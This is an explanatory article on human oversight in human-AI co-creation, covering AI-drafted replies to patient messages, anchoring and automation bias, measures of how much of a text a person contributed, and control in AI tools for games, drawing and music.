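# Who decides in human-AI co-creation, and what that means for human oversight

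## What it means to decide when a machine writes first

In human-AI co-creation, a person and an AI system both contribute content to one product, such as a story, a game level, a police report or a letter. Much of the early research concerned tools for art and games. Large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text, have since brought the same arrangement into medicine, policing and law. There the machine often writes a complete first draft, and a person finishes or approves it. Employers and regulators count on that person to catch the machine's mistakes, so it matters how much of the result the person decides.

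Patients wrote 153% more messages to their clinicians in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*), and some hospitals now use software to draft the replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in a Dutch hospital. The software sorted each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork), then sent it to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with parts of the patient's chart and fixed instructions for that category. The doctor saw the message and the draft and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. No one could send a draft without opening it for review. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies.

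### Four decisions in one reply

Suppose a patient writes to his doctor that he has had a dry cough since he started a new blood-pressure tablet, and asks whether to stop taking it. The AI's draft reply opens with a line of sympathy, explains that this kind of tablet often causes a cough, advises him to keep taking it until his next appointment, and tells him to call if the cough gets worse. The doctor reads the draft, replaces the stiff opening with a friendlier one, changes "adverse effect" to "side effect", and sends it under her own name.

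A finished text reflects at least four decisions: which matters to raise, what to claim or recommend about them, how to word it, and whether to release it. The doctor alone decided whether to release this one, and she contributed to the wording. The matters raised and the recommendation came from the draft, which didn't mention swelling of the lips or face, a rarer and far more dangerous reaction to some of these drugs. If she had started from a blank page, she might have moved him to a different tablet that day.

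The doctor may still have decided, by thinking all of this through and agreeing with the draft. Her two small changes don't show whether she did that or barely thought at all. To find out, we would need to know what she would have written without a draft.

*Effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) came close to that comparison. Six radiation oncologists in Boston answered simulated messages from cancer patients, first in their own words and then by editing GPT-4 drafts until they were clinically acceptable. The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The content of the edited replies differed sharply from that of the unaided replies, but not significantly from that of the drafts. Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 for unaided replies to 0.52 for edited ones, on a scale where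 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues suspected that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment of the patient, although the tool was meant to help them express their own.

This evidence is thin because it comes from six doctors and invented patients. Part of the gap between the doctors' own messages and their edited replies may also be harmless. A busy doctor who types 34 words leaves out advice she would gladly give if someone else did the typing, which explains the extra education and self-care tips in the edited replies. But this is a weaker explanation for why the replies stayed close to drafts that were less likely than the doctors' own messages to tell a patient to come in.

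The same thing may happen with people who aren't busy with patients. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, and they made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected. Some may have already agreed with the paragraph they received.

Counting what replies contain gives a clearer view of the first decision, what to bring up. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of clinicians' replies and machine drafts into eight themes. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of drafts from unadapted models did so. Far more of the drafts contained a medical assessment (89%, against 34% of clinicians' replies) or a treatment plan (82%, against 19%). So a doctor who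 would have asked the coughing man about his lips and his breathing is likely to open her inbox and find a draft that already gives him an answer.

These were small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and the pattern depends on the set-up. The share of drafts with a symptom question rose to 26% when the researchers described the eight themes in the instructions. There is also no single correct list of matters that every clinician would raise, so choosing what to raise takes judgement, and it matters who chooses. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that one clinician's reply, used as a draft for another, would save the second clinician only about 24% of the editing.

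The choice of what to leave out is also the hardest to recover afterwards. *For the record*, a review of software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, points out that a reviewer can correct a wrong statement on the page but has to notice an omission with nothing on the page to signal it.

Many doctors do more than the one in the example. In a case from the Dutch hospital, the draft advised a patient with norovirus to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The doctor's reply advised four weeks after the virus and added what might follow if the result was high. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of live use in which physicians kept the pleasantries and made substantive edits to the rest. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians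 corrected facts in AI-drafted notes and softened diagnoses that went beyond the evidence. A person who starts from a draft can still make all four decisions, but having the power to release the text doesn't guarantee that she has made them.

### Mixed initiative

Software designers argued about who should act, and when, long before language models could write letters. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can start a change to the shared product. Horvitz (1999) set out twelve principles for such systems in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and tried them in an email assistant called LookOut. LookOut analysed each message that its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and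 save.

The rule behind this compares expected values. Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Compared with staying idle, let b be the benefit of acting when the user wants help and c the harm of acting when the user does not. The expected benefit of acting is p × b and the expected harm is (1 − p) × c, so the machine should act only when p is greater than c / (b + c). If an unwanted calendar window does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.25.

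Horvitz told designers to expect that users would complete or refine the machine's work, which is what a hospital asks of a doctor who is given a draft. But he also advised that a machine that is unsure should do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not find a specific time in an email, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user. The Dutch system, as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe it, produced a whole reply. An appointment is also easy to check, because the email it came from is on the screen, but checking the advice about the cough requires the doctor to do most of the medical thinking needed to write it.

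Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos (2014), in *Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, applied the idea to design. They require both the human and the computer to contribute proactively, though not necessarily to the same degree. This rules out a spell-checker, which has no initiative of its own. It also rules out a generator that the user can control only by setting its parameters beforehand or editing the result afterward, which they do not consider real co-creation. Their tool, Sentient Sketchbook, offers alternative versions of a game map while the designer is still drawing it.

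By that test the doctor and her software are not co-creating, because she acts only after the draft is complete. *Beyond Following* (Lin, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, which counts a system as co-creative if both sides can contribute content. This definition is more useful for thinking about oversight, because institutions ask people to answer for texts that software drafted and they edited afterward. The stricter definition still matters because people who edit only at the end are poorly placed to shape the text.

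In *Boosting Computational Creativity with Human Interaction in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creation Tasks*, Liapis and Yannakakis divide initiative into three parts: who sets the topic, who determines when each side speaks, and who determines that the problem is solved. In the example, the patient set the topic, the software wrote first, and the doctor declared the reply finished. None of the three parts covers what the reply should recommend.

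### Autonomy, initiative and authority

*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers on control in co-creation and related fields, and offers a broader scheme that divides control into three dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to choose one's own creative actions, initiative is the ability to contribute without waiting for a request, and authority is the power to make decisions and direct the process. Each dimension ranges from full human control, through shared control, to full AI control.

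The doctor had full formal autonomy, since she could have written anything, but she chose only two phrases and the model generated the rest. At the Dutch hospital, a team of medical and technical experts also influenced the text by writing the model's instructions. These were the same for every specialty, and the doctors using the drafts could not see them.

Once the patient had written, the software had the initiative, because it produced a draft without the doctor asking for one. By contrast, Issak and colleagues rate writing with ChatGPT as shared autonomy with full human initiative and full human authority. A person who types a request to a chatbot has already decided something about what to raise, whereas the doctor had decided nothing when she first saw the draft.

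The scheme fits the doctor's case less well on authority. She could accept, change or discard the draft, and on that basis she would rate as having full human authority. Issak and colleagues give that rating to Cyborg, a theatre system in which a human curator reviews and selects AI-written lines before an actor performs them. Yet their definition of authority includes both deciding on the output and directing it, and the doctor decided whether the letter went out but did little to direct what went into it. Their ratings also rest on published descriptions of what each system allows, so a doctor would get the same score whether she weighed every sentence or read none of them.

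### Anchoring, deference and automation bias

Researchers use several overlapping terms for how someone who is free to change a draft ends up leaving it mostly unchanged. Three of them are worth distinguishing.

Anchoring occurs when seeing a first version draws the final version toward it, away from what the person would have produced alone. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who described it in 1974. A first version can have this effect whether it comes from a person or a machine, and whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the doctor would have changed the man's tablet that day if she had worked without the draft. With the draft in front of her, she opens his chart, reads his blood tests, considers the risk, and asks him to come in next week instead of waiting for his appointment next month. Her careful work has improved the advice, but it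 is still closer to the draft than to what she would have decided alone.

Deference is accepting machine output without forming a judgement of one's own, whether or not the output is good. A doctor who defers to a good draft does the patient no harm, and she sends the same letter that a careful colleague would have sent after agreeing with every line. Asking people to read more carefully might reduce deference, but probably not anchoring, because an anchored reviewer is already reading carefully.

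Automation bias is the tendency to give machine output too much weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. The doctor would show the first if she never considered swollen lips because the draft did not mention them. She would show the second if she followed the draft and told the man to continue a tablet he should stop. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of.

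*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes automation bias as uncritical deference to a system that people think is more proficient than they are. This definition makes automation bias and uncritical deference nearly the same thing, but they can occur separately. A doctor can weigh a draft with some care and still trust it too much, or approve a draft without checking it when it happens to contain no errors.

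The difference also affects how automation bias can be measured. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias and anchoring in pathology, cites a proposal to count cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. This works well when a doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the computer's, but it can't work for the coughing patient, because the doctor recorded no judgement before seeing the draft.

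### What a reviewer needs

Meaningful oversight is review by someone who can understand the output, has the power and time to change it, and does so when it is wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions a person must meet for such review to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes.

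Causal power means being able to affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The doctor's options are real because she can rewrite the reply or start again. A draft alone does not remove those options, but time pressure can in extreme cases. A reviewer who loses meaningful choice may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing a system whose drone crashed felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash when they had no meaningful choice.

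A draft most directly weakens epistemic access, the person's knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Sterz and colleagues explain that an anchor makes people selectively aware of information that agrees with it. A doctor who opens the chart after reading that the cough is a common side effect will tend to notice whatever fits that explanation. She still has the medical knowledge that would have led her to ask about swelling, but nothing on the screen reminds her of it.

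Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose mind wanders because so little happens. A long run of good drafts could have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues borrow the phrase "learned carelessness" for what follows when people stop checking a reliable system and nothing bad happens for a while, and they count it as a failure of either self-control or intentions.

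Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job that the role requires. Sterz and colleagues point to a conflict that arises when one person both uses a system and oversees it, which can affect even a well-meaning doctor. She uses the draft to get through her inbox, but she is also responsible for catching its mistakes. Accountability can discourage oversight too. If a reviewer has to file a report explaining why she overrode the machine, she may let the output stand when she can't easily put her doubts into words.

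## How to measure a person's share in a finished text

Software can record what a doctor accepted, changed and asked for, but not how she weighed the draft. Researchers have turned such records into several measures of a person's share in a text. Each measure covers only some of the four decisions (what to raise, what to recommend, how to word it, whether to release it). The simplest use only the log that a writing tool already keeps, while the most informative require an experiment.

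### Acceptance rate and share of text

An acceptance rate, such as the Dutch hospital's 58%, is the proportion of times people accepted what the machine offered. Share of text is the proportion of the final words that the person typed.

The rate at which people accept AI suggestions and the share of the final text they write themselves can give opposite impressions of the same work. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 people writing 1,445 short stories and essays with GPT-3. The writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they requested, which makes the machine look dominant, but they wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves.

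Both figures can be true because the suggestions were short and the writers didn't ask for many. When a writer pressed the tab key, the editor offered up to five possible next sentences, and the request counted as accepted if she picked one. Each sentence had at most 30 word pieces, the fragments into which a language model divides text. An average session had 11.8 requests, of which the writer accepted about 8.5. The model wrote 27.4% of an average 418-word text, or about 115 words, which is 13 to 14 words per accepted sentence.

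The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as an offer. A writer could pick only one option from each list, so she turned down most of the sentences she saw. If each sentence counts as a separate offer, the acceptance rate could be as low as 14%.

When the AI supplies complete drafts, a lower acceptance rate can go with a larger machine share of the text. A doctor who starts from the AI's draft in half of her replies and edits it lightly has a lower acceptance rate than these writers, but the machine wrote most of the words in those replies.

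Both measures give little information about where the ideas came from. In one story, GPT-3 suggested a sentence mentioning a "Dr. John", and the writer accepted it and built the next part of the plot around him. Under share of text, those later sentences count entirely as the writer's. Lee and colleagues looked for such cases by searching for new names. New names appeared in 13% of accepted suggestions in stories and 7% in essays, and writers later reused 20% and 14% of those names, respectively. This method undercounts borrowed ideas because most ideas don't involve a new name, and writers can also take ideas from suggestions they dismissed. A doctor who reads "keep taking the tablets" in a draft and types the same advice in her own words would get full credit for it.

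Averages can also hide large differences between people. Lee and colleagues scored how evenly each writer and the model took turns, from 0 (one side wrote everything) to 1 (equal turns). One writer averaged about 0.45 and another less than 0.1. Scores varied much less between topics. A department's average acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to any one doctor's rate.

Acceptance is somewhat related to how people feel about their work. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, studied 401 people who wrote about things they were grateful for. Among those who received suggested text as they typed, people who accepted more of it liked the tool better but felt less ownership and control. In the CoAuthor sessions, too, writers who typed more of the text felt more ownership, though the correlation was modest (0.3). The number of edits they made was barely correlated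 with ownership (0.1).

### Edit distance

When the machine writes a whole draft, the obvious measure of the person's share is how much they changed. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the final text. It can count characters or words, and dividing it by the length of the text makes long and short texts comparable. The calculation requires only the two versions, so a hospital could do it for every reply it sends.

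Edit distance is a fair measure of who chose the wording, but a poor measure of who chose the advice, because it gives every word the same weight. Suppose the draft for the man with the cough includes the sentence "Keep taking the tablets until your next appointment." If the doctor replaces "keep" with "stop", she reverses the recommendation with a single word edit. If she changes "Dry cough is a common side effect of these tablets" to "These tablets often give people a dry cough", she makes ten word edits, but the patient learns nothing different.

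Edit distance also compares only the first draft with the final text. A doctor who deletes the advice, checks the chart and then puts the advice back has an edit distance of zero, the same as a colleague who sent the draft unread. A log of the editing would show the difference, but it would not show that a doctor had checked the chart before touching the text.

Finally, edit distance assumes a single draft to compare the finished text with. But someone working with a chatbot may ask for three versions, take a paragraph from each of two, and have it shorten an ending she wrote herself.

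### The adoption score

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, needed a measure for this kind of back-and-forth. They ran two trials in which people wrote short stories or product pitches, some of them beside a chat window where they could ask an AI for anything. The adoption score is the share of word sequences in the final text that first appeared in the AI's output and not in the person's prompt. The calculation has four steps:

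1. List every run of n consecutive words in the final text. Jo and Raghavan used ten-word runs for stories of 250 to 350 words.
2. Search for each run in everything the AI wrote during the session. A run that never appears there belongs to the person.
3. For a run that does appear, find the earliest AI output that contains it and look at the prompt that produced this output. If the run is already in the prompt, the person wrote it first and gets the credit.
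4. Count the runs that remain, which belong to the AI, and divide by the total number of runs.

A 300-word text has 291 ten-word runs, because the last one starts at word 291. If 200 of them trace to the AI, the adoption score is 200 / 291, or 0.69.

The third step makes the score fairer than a simple comparison of texts, because people often paste in their own paragraph and ask the AI to fix the grammar, and most of what comes back is still theirs. But the rule checks only the prompt the AI is answering. If someone typed a phrase in their first request and the AI first used it when answering their second, the phrase counts as the AI's.

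The length of the run also matters. For pitches of 100 to 125 words, Jo and Raghavan used three-word runs, since a ten-word run would cover nearly a tenth of the text and a few small changes could hide a lot of copying. But two writers can easily produce the same three words by chance. Everyone writing a pitch also had the same list of product features, so if the AI had already used "5× optical zoom" and a person then took it from the list, the phrase would still count as the AI's in the score.

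Light editing can easily lower a score based on ten-word runs. Changing every tenth word of a copied 300-word draft, 30 words in all, brings the score to zero because every run then contains a change. The doctor who changes only "keep" to "stop" breaks at most ten runs, so her score falls from 1.00 to 0.97 even though she has reversed the main point of the machine's draft.

To catch paraphrases, Jo and Raghavan built a second version that compares sentences by meaning. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its content, and attributes the sentence to the AI if these numbers are close enough to those of a sentence the AI wrote earlier. It checks sentences against the prompt in the same way. The two versions ranked participants almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.94 for stories and 0.89 for pitches, so the choice of run length made little difference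 in these trials. The score may still miss who supplied the ideas, because a person can give the whole plot in one sentence and have the AI write every word of the story. Some people with high scores still said they were in control, and they may have been right about the plot.

### The likelihood score

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tried to credit people for what they put into the prompt. The researchers reasoned that if a person's instructions make the finished text easy to predict, much of its information came from that person.

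A language model assigns a probability to each word piece, given the ones before it. The surprisal of a piece is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A piece with a probability of one half carries about 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of one in a hundred carries about 4.6. Adding up all the pieces gives the surprisal of the text. The likelihood score compares this total with and without the prompt:

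score = 1 − (surprisal with the prompt / surprisal without the prompt)

If a text carries 100 nats without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6.

Xie and colleagues tested the score on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They had language models polish a complete human text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or just a subject. The scores fell in that order, as they should. Human judges also compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the score 95.93% of the time about which text had more human input. That figure slightly overstates the agreement, because the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

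Of the measures so far, this one comes closest to capturing a person's share in deciding what the text raises. A doctor who writes "ask about swelling of the lips, and move him to another tablet if there is any" makes the resulting letter much easier to predict, and she gets credit for that even if the machine wrote every word.

The score is far less suited to a letter that a person edits afterwards. If the doctor adds a sentence of her own that carries 20 nats whether or not the model sees the prompt, the totals rise from 100 and 40 to 120 and 60. The score then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, even though she has contributed more. Xie and colleagues designed the score for the model's output, and they caution that selecting and editing AI text can also be a significant contribution. They also warn against reading the score as a measure of creativity or authorship.

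### What copied codes did to the score

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, October 2026) showed that anyone can raise the score without contributing anything. The researchers gave a model the title of a news article, asked it to write the article, and told it to include eight random IDs such as "PX-7A9-A11". A model is very unlikely to produce such an ID without the prompt and almost certain to produce it with the prompt, so the ID earns nearly full credit. In a direct comparison, adding the IDs to a title raised the score by 20 points on a 100-point scale, while replacing the title with a summary of the article's key ideas raised it by 17.

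Different prompts produce different articles, so this comparison alone can't prove that the IDs caused the rise. Amin and colleagues therefore held the text fixed. They added a line of IDs to each finished article and scored the same text three times, giving the scoring model a prompt with the matching IDs, then one with no IDs, and then one with different IDs of the same form. They did this for 300 articles with each of seven language models.

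Showing the matching IDs instead of none raised every article's score, and raised the average by 32 to 51 points, depending on the model. With one model, the same text went from 0.17, which suggests mostly machine work, to 0.68, which suggests mostly human work. Matching IDs also produced scores 16 to 29 points higher than wrong IDs did, so a large part of the gain was a reward for exact copying, not just a result of making the line's layout easier to guess.

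The score of a whole text is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by each part's surprisal, regardless of how much the part matters to the reader. Suppose an article has 400 nats of surprisal and scores 0.40, and someone adds a line of IDs that has 100 nats and scores 0.95. The IDs make up a fifth of the total surprisal, so the score rises to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.51.

Amin and colleagues accept that the score is right by definition to credit the person for supplying the IDs if contribution means every bit of information in the prompt, and that in a laboratory protocol an ID may be exactly what matters. But a random code adds no event, claim or argument to a news story, and few people who ask how much of a text is human want to know how many codes it contains. The researchers' attack is also conspicuous, and subtler versions, such as asking for rare words, did little in small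 tests. In medicine, however, the same problem would arise without an attack, because drug names, doses and test results are also hard to guess and easy to copy. Amin and colleagues note that the score credits names, numbers and technical terms in the same way as IDs.

The score also depends on which records the scorer can see. When the researchers let the models themselves work the IDs into the articles, one model's articles averaged 0.85 if the scorer saw the full prompt and 0.15 if it saw only the request for an article. A software company with complete logs and an inspector with partial ones could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same document.

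Xie and colleagues also proposed a version that needs no prompt and estimates the least a person must have contributed. It fails similarly because, without a prompt, unusual text looks human, so adding eight random codes raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.68.

### Why a transcript cannot show who wrote the prompt

Amin and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on random codes. Two people can have identical recorded prompts and final texts even if one worked out the claims herself and asked a model to polish them, while the other pasted in claims and a prompt that a different model had produced. Any method that uses only the transcript must give both people the same score.

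This sets a minimum for the worst-case error. If the first person's true contribution is 0.8 and the second's is 0, the safest guess is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 in both cases. A better language model can't reduce this minimum, because it can learn which history is more common but not which one happened. Estimates from transcripts can still be accurate on average where people nearly always work in one known way.

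The adoption score has the same gap, since its third step treats everything in the prompt as the person's own. In ordinary office use, that assumption is often wrong even when nobody cheats. At the Dutch hospital, the software assembled the prompts, so both scores would credit the doctor with all of their content, though she had typed none of it. Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about who contributed what need evidence of how the text came about, such as authenticated logs and revision histories.

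### Comparing people who saw the text with people who did not

Another way around the problem is to measure what difference the machine's text made instead of tracing words. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and do two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They measured how similar each response was to the suggestion for that task, including responses from people who had not seen it.

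On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the baseline score, from responses written without the suggestion, was already 0.642 because everyone was writing about the same story. With the suggestion, the score was 0.676. The difference of 0.034 could be due to chance, but someone who looked only at the second score would conclude that the AI had shaped most of the content.

Welzel and Vincent measured four kinds of similarity. Word overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either, rose from 0.093 to 0.108. Structural similarity rose from 0.025 to 0.042, and agreement in sentiment (whether the text is positive, negative or neutral about its subject) rose from 0.040 to 0.092. So the suggestions affected wording and tone even where people didn't copy them.

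The participants' own accounts differed somewhat from the measures. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording. The measures may have missed some of this influence on ideas because the baseline for meaning was already high and had little room to rise. These results are tentative because the study was small and tested many outcomes. Most of the effect came from the analytical task, where people saw a complete answer. In the creative task they saw only an outline, so it is unclear whether the kind of help or the kind of task made the difference.

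Similarity to the AI's text also doesn't prove harm. Welzel and Vincent reserve the term "overreliance" for cases where following the AI demonstrably makes things worse, and they did not test for this. Like edit distance, word overlap can miss a reversal in meaning, since two letters that differ only in "keep" and "stop" are almost identical by either measure.

### The anchoring index

The most direct way to find out whether drafts change decisions is to vary the draft at random and look at what people decide. Psychologists have a simple index for this. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), one group estimates a set of uncertain quantities with no help. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates then serve as the low and high anchors. New participants see one of the two anchors, say whether the true value is higher or lower, and give their own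 estimate. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments, the original study had 53 students in the unaided group and 103 in the anchored group, and covered 15 quantities.

The anchoring index is the difference between the median answers of the two anchored groups, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors.

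The same calculation works for drafts. Suppose a hospital gives a group of doctors an invented case and randomly assigns each doctor one of two draft letters. One proposes follow-up in 10 days and the other in 30, but they are otherwise identical. The doctors edit the letters as they normally would. If the median follow-up time in the final letters is 14 days for the first group and 26 for the second, the index is (26 − 14) / (30 − 10), or 0.6. On average, 60% of the difference between the drafts remained after the doctors' review.

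A third group that works without a draft makes it possible to measure the effect of each draft separately. If this group's median is 16 days, the short draft pulled answers down by 2 of a possible 6 days (0.33), and the long draft pulled them up by 10 of a possible 14 (0.71). The hospital would then know that its doctors resist a draft that is too hasty better than one that is too relaxed, which the single figure of 0.6 does not show.

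For comparison, Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean index of 0.49, and *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, found 0.61. Anchors also influence experts working in their own field. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter on this research, describes judges who considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months in prison. Their sentences differed by almost 8 months, an index of about 0.36.

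Participants in these studies answered with numbers, but the same arithmetic works for yes-or-no choices, which make up much of what matters in a letter. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could receive a draft that keeps the man with the cough on his tablet, and the other half a draft that moves him to another one. If 30% of the first group and 70% of the second move him, the draft shifted the decision by 40 percentage points. A similar test could include the question about swollen lips in only half of the drafts, to measure how the draft affects what doctors raise. Of the approaches here, only randomised drafts can isolate the draft's effect on a particular recommendation or omission.

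How much influence an experiment finds can depend on which outcome it measures. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that anchors strongly affected doctors' estimates of risk but not the treatments they chose. A hospital would have been alarmed if it had measured only the estimates, but would have found no effect if it had measured only the treatments. Holding the doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the effect on their estimates.

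The index describes a group, so it can't be calculated for a single letter. It also doesn't distinguish undue influence from good sense. The anchors in these experiments were often arbitrary, but a draft from a capable system contains real information, and a doctor who is unsure about follow-up may be right to move towards the draft. To find out whether reviewers follow a draft when they shouldn't, experimenters have to know that the draft is wrong, which is why they seed errors.

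None of these measures says much about the decision to release, although an acceptance rate does count the drafts that a doctor threw away.

| Measure | What it needs | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | A log of offers and choices | Whether people take what the tool offers, including whole drafts | How much text each offer adds, and what people change afterwards |
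| Share of text | A log of who inserted each word | Wording | Matters and recommendations that the person took from the AI and retyped |
| Edit distance | The draft and the final text | How much of the wording changed | The importance of a change, and checks that led to no change |
| Adoption score | The final text and the whole conversation | Wording copied from any of several AI outputs | Who had the ideas, and who wrote the prompt |
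| Likelihood score | The prompt, the text and a language model's probabilities | How far the prompt predicts the text, including matters and recommendations it specifies | The importance of what it credits, later editing, and who wrote the prompt |
| Similarity with a no-AI baseline | Texts by people who saw the suggestion and people who did not | Average influence on wording, structure and tone, and less reliably on content | Reversed advice in similar words, and whether the influence did harm |
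| Anchoring index | Different drafts assigned at random | Average influence on one chosen matter or recommendation | Everything the experimenter did not vary, individual letters, and whether following the draft was reasonable |

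## Who leads in drawing, music and game-design tools

A poor picture, song or game level harms no one, and most of the tools for making them let the person delete whatever the machine adds. Most researchers who studied these tools judged who led by asking people how the process had felt, and some counted what people kept. Only a few compared the finished work with what people made on their own.

### Game levels

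Sentient Sketchbook only offers alternatives, which the designer can take or ignore. *Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager* (Guzdial, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested a more active AI partner in Morai Maker, an editor for building levels in the style of Super Mario Bros. The person places some pieces and presses a button to end the turn, and the AI then adds its own pieces directly to the level. It can't delete anything, so it can't undo the person's design.

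In the first study, 84 people, mostly students, each used two of three AI partners, building one level with each. They then ranked the two on questions such as which was more fun and which helped more. None of the three partners ranked clearly above the others. On average, participants deleted 60% of what the AI had added.

In the second study, 14 designers who had published games thought aloud while working with a new AI that learned from their deletions. They deleted 45% of its additions, a smaller share than in the first study. Guzdial and colleagues caution against reading much into the drop, and both the participants and the AI differed between the studies. Nine designers preferred the tool with the AI, two preferred it without, and three had no preference.

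The designers expected the AI to play four roles and often moved between them within a session. Some treated it as a friend and used it for fun. Some wanted a collaborator with ideas of its own, and some wanted a student who would follow their rules. Others treated it as a manager whose suggestions they should follow or whose approval they needed. One designer planned to add some blocks "to satisfy its needs".

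The manager role is the most relevant to oversight, because these designers deferred to the software even though they could delete anything and it gave them no orders. Under the three-part scheme in *MOSAAIC*, they would probably still count as having full human authority. Counting deletions also misses this kind of deference. It can't distinguish a designer who rearranges her own work to suit a stray AI block from one who liked the block from the start, since neither deletes anything.

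The designers could also ask a researcher why the AI had made a particular addition, but only three did. Most made up their own reasons. One asked whether the AI had any model of the game's mechanics, was told it did not, and still said the AI was adding something to help the players.

### Drawing and music

DuetDraw, a drawing tool from 2018, has two modes. Guzdial and colleagues describe one as having the person lead and the AI assist, and the other as swapping those roles. The 30 people who tried it always wanted to lead, and wanted the AI to explain its intentions only when they asked. Yet they were more content when the tool gave them detailed instructions.

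*Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020) found that a popular music generator overwhelmed beginners with material and frustrated them with unpredictable results. The team then built an editor with more controls, also described in *Cococo* (2020). Users could have the AI rewrite only certain voices (such as the bass line) or certain bars, make the music happier or sadder, and choose among several versions. In a test with 21 people, the controls increased users' sense of control and of owning the piece.

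More ambitious musicians had similar trouble. *AI Song Contest* (Huang, Koops and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 13 teams, 61 people in all, who had written songs with AI. The teams found the models hard to steer. They also could not easily break the AI's process into pieces that matched the separate parts they built songs from.

By 2026, control had become less of an obstacle in at least some tools. The 98 beginners in *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* (2026) found both systems they tried easy to control. The tools and the people were different, so the comparison can't show which changes helped.

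Controlling a tool is also different from feeling that the result is one's own. *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* followed musicians for four weeks as they used a tool that needed a strong musical idea from them to produce variations. They then had to develop the promising moments into complete ideas themselves, and this dependence on their skill strengthened their sense of ownership. In *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026), people decided when the AI would add to a shared doodle. One participant said that when the AI contributed more, the result "doesn't really feel like mine", even after adding to it. This is only one participant's comment, but it suggests that choosing when the AI acts may not make up for how much it adds.

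### Who starts a change

*Exploring the Design Space of Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity Systems* (Lin, Ehsan and colleagues, 2023) compared ways for a person and an AI to communicate their intentions to each other. In the study, 185 people wrote ten-line stories, which the researchers treated as a game development task. Each story had to begin with business, end with sports and mention soccer.

In the full version of their tool, either the person or the AI could start an exchange, which could add material or comment on existing material, and could concern one part of the story or the whole, in any combination. For example, the person could write a line or ask whether a line was off topic, and the AI could suggest a sentence or give a tip about quality. Each participant used the full version and one of six reduced versions, each of which lacked one type of exchange. They then chose between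 the two on seven questions about things such as enjoyment, ease of expression and story quality.

Participants seemed to miss starting exchanges themselves much more than they missed the AI starting them. When the reduced version lacked exchanges started by the person, 65% to 74% of participants preferred the full version, depending on the question, and the preference was statistically significant on six of the seven questions. When the reduced version lacked exchanges started by the AI, only 41% to 56% preferred the full version, and none of the differences was significant.

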